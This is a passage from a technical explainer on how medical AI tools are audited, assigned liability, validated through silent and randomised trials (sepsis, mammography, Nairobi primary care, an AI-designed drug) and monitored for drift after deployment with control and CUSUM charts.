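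The act's rule on logs is also weak for diseases that develop slowly. Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a missed cancer may take two years to appear. A clinic that deletes its logs after six months will often have lost the photograph and the score by the time it learns of the error.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft annex on AI to its rules for drug factories. For tasks that critically affect patients or products, the draft allows only models that stop learning after training and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes language models from such tasks. The test data must be independent of the training data, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. A model with low confidence should mark a result "undecided". The draft is not binding, but inspectors would hold factories to a final version.

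The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers the organisation more than the model, including a governance structure, local checks for risk and bias, continuing quality monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it and stay accredited. Common technical standards are also still being developed. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the American Medical Association commits to working with regulators and developers on a framework for evaluating and validating decision-support tools.

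### Whether a passed audit shows safety

An audit can reduce the chance that an approved tool is unsafe but can't eliminate it, and the reduction depends on how many unsafe tools the audit catches. Suppose 20 of 100 tools are unsafe. If the auditors fail 14 of them and wrongly fail 4 of the 80 safe ones, then 6 of the 82 tools that pass are unsafe, or about 7%. If the developers choose the evidence and the auditors catch only 4 unsafe tools, while still failing 4 safe ones, then 16 of the 92 that pass are unsafe, or about 17%. A hospital learns almost nothing from a pass in that case, because 20% of the tools were unsafe before the audit.

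Announced audits can miss deliberate fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while holding a European quality certificate. PIP paid the certifier, which announced its visits, and staff hid the evidence beforehand. European device law now requires certifiers to make at least one unannounced visit every five years. An auditor of an AI model could similarly submit test cases through a hospital's ordinary account, so that the developer could not recognise them.

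Reputation alone may not keep auditors honest when the companies they audit pay them, although a common argument is that accountants are paid this way and value a reputation for honesty more than any one client. The best evidence against relying on reputation is a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013. Under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Nobody has run the same experiment on medical AI, but all three changes could be applied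 to its audits because none depends on what the auditor measures.

Developers can help find faults in their own models, as they did on the team that found the faults in the hip-fracture model. They know their system's weak points and can test it more thoroughly than an outsider whose only access is a web portal. But they may have less reason to publish what they find when a sale depends on it, and an outside auditor with the right to publish matters most in those cases.

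A sound audit also goes out of date. If the developer replaces version 3 with version 4 in June, a certificate from May describes a model that the hospital no longer uses to read photographs. The certificate should name the version it covers, and the hospital's software should show which version is running. Rules for approving updates can save auditors from repeating the whole audit each time, but someone still has to test whether version 4 finds the cancers that version 3 found.

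### How far hospitals check for themselves

A hospital's own test can show whether a model works on its patients and equipment, which a national certificate cannot. Yesil Science's *Hospitals Adopt AI Without Testing It First* (2026) reports that over 90% of health systems use outside companies' AI, but less than half have the means to test and validate it properly. The article doesn't name the survey behind these figures. They roughly fit a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, in which 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. On those figures, more than half the hospitals with such models might not have noticed the failure on darker skin.

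Doctors and statisticians can also overlook what bothers patients. *Patients Are Auditing Hospital AI Tools* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Stanford Health Care has patients review AI tools before it introduces them. The patients' concerns were mostly about communication and trust, such as an automatic summary leaving out personal details or a screen coming between them and the doctor. These concerns affect safety because a patient who distrusts the tool may withhold information the doctor needs for a diagnosis. However, patient review is too slow to keep pace with frequent software updates. It is a full audit only if the hospital sets criteria and the panel's objections can stop or change a purchase; otherwise it is consultation, which may still be useful.

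### Who answers for a missed cancer

Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share the work of auditing. University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) quotes their term for the wider system of oversight, "algorithmovigilance", which echoes "pharmacovigilance", the monitoring of drugs for side effects. Sharing the work doesn't settle who is liable when a patient is harmed.

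The AMA, the largest US doctors' organisation, published its answer on 29 October 2026, a Thursday, as Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports. It gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the reasoning: doctors should not have to stand between AI and harm when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to put this into effect. Bettelheim lists what it wants:

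| Party | Position under the AMA's policy |
|---|---|
| Developer | Carries adequate liability insurance, discloses the product's limits and performance, and answers for injuries its product causes |
| Hospital, insurer or vendor that requires a particular tool | Answers for harmful errors that result from the required use |
| Doctor | Has legal protection when a patient is injured despite use of the tool as intended |

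The AMA represents doctors, and its plan predictably moves liability away from them. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, arguing that outsiders cannot see inside the models. The AMA's argument is strongest where a doctor has no chance to intervene. If software sorts patients by urgency and misjudges one, the attending doctor may never learn of the error. A model may also recommend a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. The argument is weaker when a doctor examines an obvious melanoma and accepts the software's verdict of "harmless". Full protection from liability in that case would remove one reason to look carefully, and experiments on automation bias show that doctors already follow wrong advice too often.

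The rule on required tools could also be easy to avoid. A hospital might call the skin model optional but schedule so many patients per hour that no doctor could manage without it. A law would have to consider how the clinic works in practice, which an audit of the organisation would need to examine.

Mandatory insurance could do more for safety than the AMA's other proposals. An insurer loses money when it covers a tool that harms patients, so it has its own reason to demand a thorough audit before setting the premium. If the insurer chooses the auditors, they would also depend less on the developer's goodwill.

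Contracts now often determine who is liable for harm from clinical AI. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can require a hospital to cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit, which gives the vendor less reason to prevent errors.

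Patients also have to prove what went wrong. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects them to have trouble getting information about how a product works and showing that it caused the injury, while the companies and hospitals involved blame each other. The case of the woman whose melanoma the skin model rated harmless may depend on whether the clinic kept her photograph, the score and the model's version number. With those records, an expert can run the same model again and compare its answer with the doctor's notes.

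## Testing in real conditions before relying on a model

An audit can trace a missed cancer to a fault in a model, but a clinic needs to find such faults before patients depend on the model's answers. Researchers look for them with a series of tests, each closer to ordinary use than the one before.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Try the model on cases from the original collection that it did not train on | Whether it only memorised its training cases |
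| External validation | Try it on cases from other places or times | Whether it depends on one hospital's patients, scanners or habits |
| Silent trial | Run it on live cases and hide its output from the staff | Whether it copes with data as they arrive, including gaps, delays and new formats |
| Prospective use | Show staff the output and record what they do | Whether it helps them, misleads them or goes unnoticed |
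| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients or doctors get the model | Whether patients do better because of it |

A model can fail any of these tests after passing all the earlier ones. *TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing medical AI, warns that tests on stored data can substantially overestimate reliability, because real clinics work under time pressure and with incomplete information. The cheaper tests are still worth running, partly because they help explain later failures. If a randomised trial finds no benefit, a silent trial can show whether the model's answers were wrong or the staff ignored correct ones.

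### A silent trial that exposed a file format

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. In some infants it clears up without treatment, while others need surgery, and telling them apart can take years of scans and some painful tests. A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model to identify obstructed kidneys from ultrasound images. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, report that the model's AUC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial on 523 kidneys in late 2020.

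The model classed every kidney as obstructed. It correctly identified all 136 that were, but was wrong about the other 387. A report that gave only its sensitivity would have shown 100%. In live use, those errors could have led to needless invasive tests, but the doctors never saw the output.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more obstructions on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before running the model raised the AUC to 0.85. An external validation might have missed this fault, since researchers who assemble a dataset often convert all the images to one format.

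Kwong and colleagues had developed the fix using data from those 523 kidneys, so they needed new cases to test it. They retrained the model on the old and new images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUC was 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

A silent trial can also count how often a model receives data from patients outside the range it was built for, as *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends. There is no agreed standard for running silent trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project to write guidance.

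### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation using 38,455 past hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model found 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

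The model also raised many false alarms. It would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the true cases. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each one who might have been treated sooner because of an alert.

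Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards is accurate but too late to be useful.

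In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model would find 60% of the sepsis cases for which it had a usable score.

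| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. In the patients it correctly flagged, it typically gave a warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests. But the hospitals needed different alert thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have found fewer there. A higher AUC also did not guarantee more accurate alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

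The last row of the table matters for safety. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Once those patients are included, the model found only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases (60% of the 69.9% not left out). Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

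Testing in live use, as this study did, introduces a bias that a silent trial avoids. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so be counted as correct. The new version issued alerts while the old one ran silently, so any such bias favoured the new version. The bias was probably small, since recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

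### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers can answer the question about patients with a randomised trial. Gommers and colleagues published the final results of the Swedish mammography trial in January 2026. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard reading. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports the sensitivity and specificity. The cancer counts in the table follow from these figures.

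| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers is a difference of about 11 women. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than standard reading, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

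The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of those might never have harmed the women, and finding them would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were invasive but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round can help settle this, because if AI simply found the cancers earlier, more should turn up in the standard group later.

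The trial's workflow limited the harm from a wrong score. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software never cleared a woman by itself. If it gave a tumour a low score, the examination lost its second reading, but one radiologist still read it. A false alarm led to an extra reading, not directly to a recall.

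Suppose the software gives low scores to 100 tumours, and each radiologist misses 30% of them. If the software could clear women without a radiologist, the clinic would miss all 100. With one radiologist it would miss 30, and with two it would miss between 9 and 30, depending on how often they overlook the same tumours. When there is only one radiologist, that radiologist also sees the software's output, which could encourage automation bias.

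The trial's result depends on this workflow as much as on the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the trial with the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, which tested AI in place of one of two radiologists and also on its own, and with a Korean study in which AI assisted a single reader. The review calculates a combined effect but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions. ScreenTrustCAD found that AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. In the randomised trial, however, a radiologist read every examination, so its result would not justify letting the same software dismiss low-scoring examinations on its own.

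### Warnings for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. A green light means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes every decision, so if the tool misses an error, the patient gets the care the officer would have given without it.

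*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study by Penda and OpenAI of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians an AI decision-support tool and ran it silently for the others. Doctors who did not know which group a visit came from then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool. Treatment errors were 13% less common, occurring in about 49% of visits compared with 57% in the other group.

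These ratings have weaknesses. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

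In the first month of the rollout, roughly 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. When many clinicians used the tool at once, answers arrived too late to act on, a delay that had not appeared in earlier testing. Some clinicians wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, adjusted the thresholds, coached staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of visits ending with an unresolved one then fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%.

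Hiding correct warnings can also harm patients. In the silent group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who was not shown the tool's several red warnings about the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. A silent trial of a tool meant to detect emergencies therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for when someone will act on a hidden warning.

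Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a later, separate randomised trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

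The 16 clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The estimate changed direction with adjustment, which makes it weak evidence of a benefit, and Agweyu and colleagues do not claim one. They did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records, and no serious harm that they attributed to the tool.

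One explanation is that clinicians often did not follow the advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. It was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because its designers had planned for treatment failures to fall by half. A trial would need about 73,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.8%, and more to account for patients who share a clinician.

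Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and, after a prompt from the tool, sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. The trial's average does not contradict her story, because such cases may be too rare to change it, and a missed heart defect might cause no visible trouble within 14 days. But one anecdote cannot show how often the tool helps, or how often it distracts a clinician from something else.

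### Sorting false leads in the laboratory

Models that search for drugs need the same progression of tests. A team can test a model first on held-out compounds, then on newer compounds with different structures. It can then run the equivalent of a silent trial by recording the model's predictions before the laboratory runs its experiments, and testing compounds regardless of what the model predicted. The unpublished structures of the Mac1 protein provided a similar test for co-folding models.

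Suppose 1% of 10,000 compounds are active against a disease protein, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It selects 80 of the 100 active compounds and 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only 14% of its 575 leads are active. That is still much better than choosing 575 compounds at random, which would find about six active ones. Improving specificity would help more than improving sensitivity, because raising sensitivity to 90% would add 10 active compounds, while raising specificity to 99% would remove 396 false leads.

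Laboratory tests called assays must then separate the active leads from the inactive ones. An assay with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% would keep 72 of the active compounds and about 10 of the inactive ones, so 88% of the remaining leads would be active. Using a different kind of assay next is better than repeating the first, because a compound that glows will look active every time in an assay that measures light. Even a compound that passes two different assays may be toxic or fail to reach the diseased tissue.

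### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further in clinical testing than most AI-found drugs. The disease progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used one AI system to identify TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, as a target, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. MedPath's *AI-discovered drug rentosertib shows promising phase IIa results for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* describes a placebo-controlled Phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 22 sites in China.

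That trial mainly tested safety over 12 weeks. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports an average gain of 98.4 ml at the highest daily dose and an average loss of 20.3 ml with placebo. The difference is about 119 ml, but the published intervals for the two groups imply a 95% interval of roughly −10 to 250 ml for that difference. The result justified a larger trial but did not establish that the drug works. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that led patients to stop treatment.

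Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico Medicine would skip Phase 2b, the usual intermediate trial, in China. The Phase 3 trial is to compare rentosertib with placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the trial on 7 July, and the first patient received a dose on 9 September, according to a later company statement. A year of treatment will show much more clearly whether the drug slows the disease and whether it causes side effects that take months to appear.

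If the trial succeeds, it will validate one molecule, at one dose, for patients like those enrolled, but not the AI systems that found it. The trial compares the drug with a placebo, so it cannot show what chemists would have found without AI. Success would make TNIK a more credible target, although a drug can also work through an effect its designers did not intend. To judge the discovery method, outsiders would need the results for every candidate it produced. If a company tested ten drugs that each had a 10% chance of success, it would have a 65% chance of at least one success even if its method were no better than average. If rentosertib fails, that single result will also be too little evidence to show that the method is useless.

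Clinical trials are a fail-safe for drug discovery because they do not depend on how anyone found the molecule. A drug that shows no benefit in a Phase 3 trial fails, however persuasive the model's explanation for it was. A wrong prediction about toxicity can still hurt the first volunteers, which is why early trials start with small doses and few people.

### Whether trials are too slow

Few medical AI products have faced a comparable test. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only 2.5% of the devices were linked to registered prospective trials. The search relied partly on automated queries and on links in FDA documents,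 so it may have missed some trials.

Developers can object that a trial's result is obsolete by the time it is published. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* was already testing version 2.1. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, which newer models had surpassed before the paper was published. Agweyu and colleagues call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

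The objection is right about particular versions, but the Kenyan trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. Publication took another 11 months. Teams could release their main results much sooner, at least for outcomes that appear within weeks. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and faster publication would not shorten that wait.

Researchers can also keep a trial running and replace the model inside it. In an adaptive platform trial, they add and drop treatments while continuing the comparison with ordinary care. RECOVERY, a British platform trial of COVID-19 treatments, began in March 2020 and had shown by June that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. A hospital network could test successive models in the same way, but each version would need enough patients of its own, so monthly updates would leave too few patients for each comparison.

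Developers can also agree in advance which updates they may make and which tests each must pass. The FDA already accepts this arrangement for medical devices. A new version might have to match the old one on stored cases and then in a short silent trial. This works only if studies record which version they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 27% of 131 studies of eye-imaging products did so.

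Existing records can help researchers choose which version of a model to test. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past decisions to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed a model. If a model recommends drug A for some patients, researchers can look at what happened to similar patients who received it. The estimate will be wrong if doctors chose drug A for reasons that the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looked.

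How much retesting an update needs should depend on what else protects the patient. If a new mammography model replaces the old one in the same role and a radiologist still reads every image, testing it on stored cases and in a silent trial may be enough. Removing that radiologist would change the safeguard that the Swedish trial tested, so the clinic would need a new randomised trial even if the software stayed the same.

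## Monitoring after deployment

A trial tests one version of a model on patients from one period. Afterwards, the hospital buys new scanners, diseases change, and staff form habits around the tool. Drift is change over time in a deployed model's inputs or performance, and monitoring is meant to detect it early enough to act.

Drift is common but not universal. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The combinations came from several fields, and the review warns against treating the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

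### What can change

| What changes | In a hospital | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A new CT scanner produces larger images with thinner slices | An X-ray detector slips out of alignment and shifts every peak |
| The link between inputs and outcomes | In a viral epidemic, fever becomes a poorer sign of bacterial sepsis | A new supplier's powder has coarser grains, so the same recipe yields less product |
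| The way people use the tool | Radiologists stop questioning the model's answers | Chemists skip the second measurement that used to confirm an identification |

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from its Epic sepsis model, as Finlayson and other researchers reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021. COVID-19 had brought in many feverish patients without bacterial sepsis, and the model kept raising alerts about them. Their temperature readings were correct, so a check for faulty data would have found nothing wrong.

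The right fix depends on the cause. A technician can realign the detector, and a developer can retrain the sepsis model on newer patients, but retraining a model does not solve the problem if radiologists have stopped checking its output.

### Input checks and reference cases

A simple input check compares each image's recorded settings with those the model has handled before. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe one at the Mayo Clinic that sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its earlier range.

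Other checks examine the image itself. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated monitoring two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts. Some of the team work for the company behind the monitoring platform. At one trust, a program that compared image features flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, and about 90% of the flagged images had a real quality issue, such as poor positioning. The number of flags isn't evidence of drift, because the researchers set the cut-off near the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so a little under a tenth were bound to exceed it.

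A reference case is a stored case with a known answer that the hospital reruns at intervals. For example, a clinic could send 50 stored mammograms through its live system every Monday. A model that always gives the same output for the same input should reproduce every score exactly, so a single changed score means someone has altered the software, its settings or the path the images take. The stored cases have to enter at the start of that path. In the Toronto kidney study, a change of file format ruined the model's accuracy, and loading reference images directly as JPEG files would not have revealed the fault. Reference cases also cannot reveal a change in the patients, because the cases stay the same.

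In a laboratory, the reference case is a standard, a material with known properties. For X-ray diffraction, many laboratories use silicon powder, whose strongest peak lies at about 28.44° at the usual wavelength. If the peak appears at 28.54° and the whole scale has shifted, the software can subtract 0.1° from later readings. It should also withhold any identification made since the last good check. The main peaks of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are less than 0.4° apart, so an error of 0.1° would change the estimated composition of A-Lab's mixture of the two by about a quarter of the whole range.

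### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a number over time, with limits that mark its ordinary variation. Suppose a model has long flagged 10% of the 400 chest X-rays that a hospital takes each week. The average is 40 flags a week, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 6. Hospitals usually set the limits three standard deviations from the average, here at 22 and 58. A week with 70 flags would need an explanation. But if a new scanner raised the average from 40 to 46, nearly every weekly count would still fall inside the limits, and it would take about 40 weeks on average for one to fall outside them.

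A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations instead of judging each week alone. The hospital first chooses the rise it wants to catch, here 6 flags a week, and adds half of that to the normal average, which gives 43. Each week it updates a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 43),

where x_t is the number of flags that week. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset a later rise. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit, here 24, or four standard deviations.

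| Week | Flags | Flags minus 43 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 44 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 50 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | 48 | 5 | 17 |
| 6 | 45 | 2 | 19 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 28 (alarm) |

No week came near the control chart's limit of 58. With these settings, the CUSUM chart takes about eight weeks on average to detect the rise and gives a false alarm once every five or six years. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* favours CUSUM for radiology because methods that compare successive time windows tend to miss small, gradual shifts.

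A plain count also rises when the hospital sees older patients. Luis and colleagues therefore used each patient's age and sex to estimate the probability p that the model would report a given finding. To look for a doubling of the odds, a risk-adjusted chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) when the model reports the finding and ln(1/(1 + p)) when it doesn't. For a patient with p = 0.1, a report adds 0.60 and no report subtracts 0.10. For a patient with p = 0.5, a report adds 0.29, since it is less surprising, and no report subtracts 0.41.

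The charts signalled a change in four findings across the two products. Luis and colleagues set each limit so that a stable model would cross it about 5% of the time. A hospital with 40 such charts should therefore expect about two false alarms, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their four signals may be due to chance. The charts track only how often a model reports a finding, so they would miss a model that still flagged 10% of patients but began to flag the wrong ones.

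### Agreement and sampled expert review

Tracking how often people accept a model's answers can reveal changes in how they use it. At one of the two trusts Luis and colleagues studied, four readers accepted the AI's output in about 70% of cases at the start and, by the fitted trend, about 83% ten sessions later. At the other, agreement stayed near 72%. No individual reader crossed the limits on a CUSUM chart. The readers whose agreement rose may have learned to trust a good tool, or they may have stopped checking its output. Luis and colleagues had no confirmed diagnoses, so they could not tell which.

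Experts can check a deployed model's accuracy by judging a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software has cleared by itself. According to the paper, incident reports are not enough because people seldom file them for medical devices. Sampling takes a lot of work when errors are rare. A hospital would need to review about 1,600 cleared X-rays to notice that the share with a missed abnormality had doubled from 0.5% to 1%.

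Some hospitals may have a second model, a "judge", review the first one's output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that clinicians still audit a random sample, and that the hospital run a CUSUM chart on how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. In its example, software writes the notes of medical visits, and clinicians might find more and more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores hold steady.

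### How long a rise in missed cancers takes to notice

Suppose a screening programme misses 5% of cancers, and a faulty update raises this to 8%. The number of confirmed cancers needed to notice the rise is

n = [(1.645√(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842√(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.08 − 0.05)]²,

or about 380. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. At 6 cancers per 1,000 screens, 380 cancers take about 64,000 screens. A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would need more than three years, and then up to two more for the last interval cancers to appear. About 11 of the 380 women would have had their cancers missed because of the update.

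Larger faults can be detected sooner. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 43 cancers, or some 7,000 screens. Pooling data also helps. Ten such clinics together would reach 64,000 screens in about four months, although a fault in one clinic's scanner would be diluted by data from the other nine. Testing more often raises the risk of false alarms. A clinic that ran a separate test at the 5% significance level on each month's data would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

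Outcome data come too late to be a clinic's main protection against a moderate fault. When the clinic knows the date of an update, it can run the old and new versions of the AI on the same stored mammograms that day and have radiologists review every image on which the versions disagree. The clinic still needs outcome data to catch faults that nobody thought to test for.

### When a successful alert looks like a false alarm

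A model that changes treatment also changes the data people use to judge it. Suppose a sepsis model raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would go into septic shock with ordinary care. Doctors treat all 100 early, and only 20 go into shock. Because early treatment prevented 40 cases, the records now contain 80 apparent false alarms instead of 40, and the alert's measured positive predictive value has dropped from 60% to 20%.

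Retraining on those records would make things worse, since the new model would learn that such patients are at low risk. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of heart disease. A high score can lead a doctor to prescribe statins, and a model retrained on the patients who took them would underestimate the risk of similar patients.

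One response is to monitor only the patients who did not get the extra treatment. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, show when this is valid. The hospital has to compare patients with the same predicted risk, because most untreated patients are low-risk. Also, either the treatment decision must depend only on recorded information, or the difference between treated and untreated patients must stay constant.

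Among patients with a predicted risk of 60%, for example, doctors treat those who look sickest, so the risk among the untreated might be 40%. If that figure later rises to 50%, the hospital can infer that the true risk at that score has risen by 10 points, provided that doctors still choose patients in the same way. But if doctors come to trust the alerts and treat nearly everyone, only the healthiest patients go untreated. The risk among the untreated might then fall to 25%, even though neither the model nor the disease has changed.

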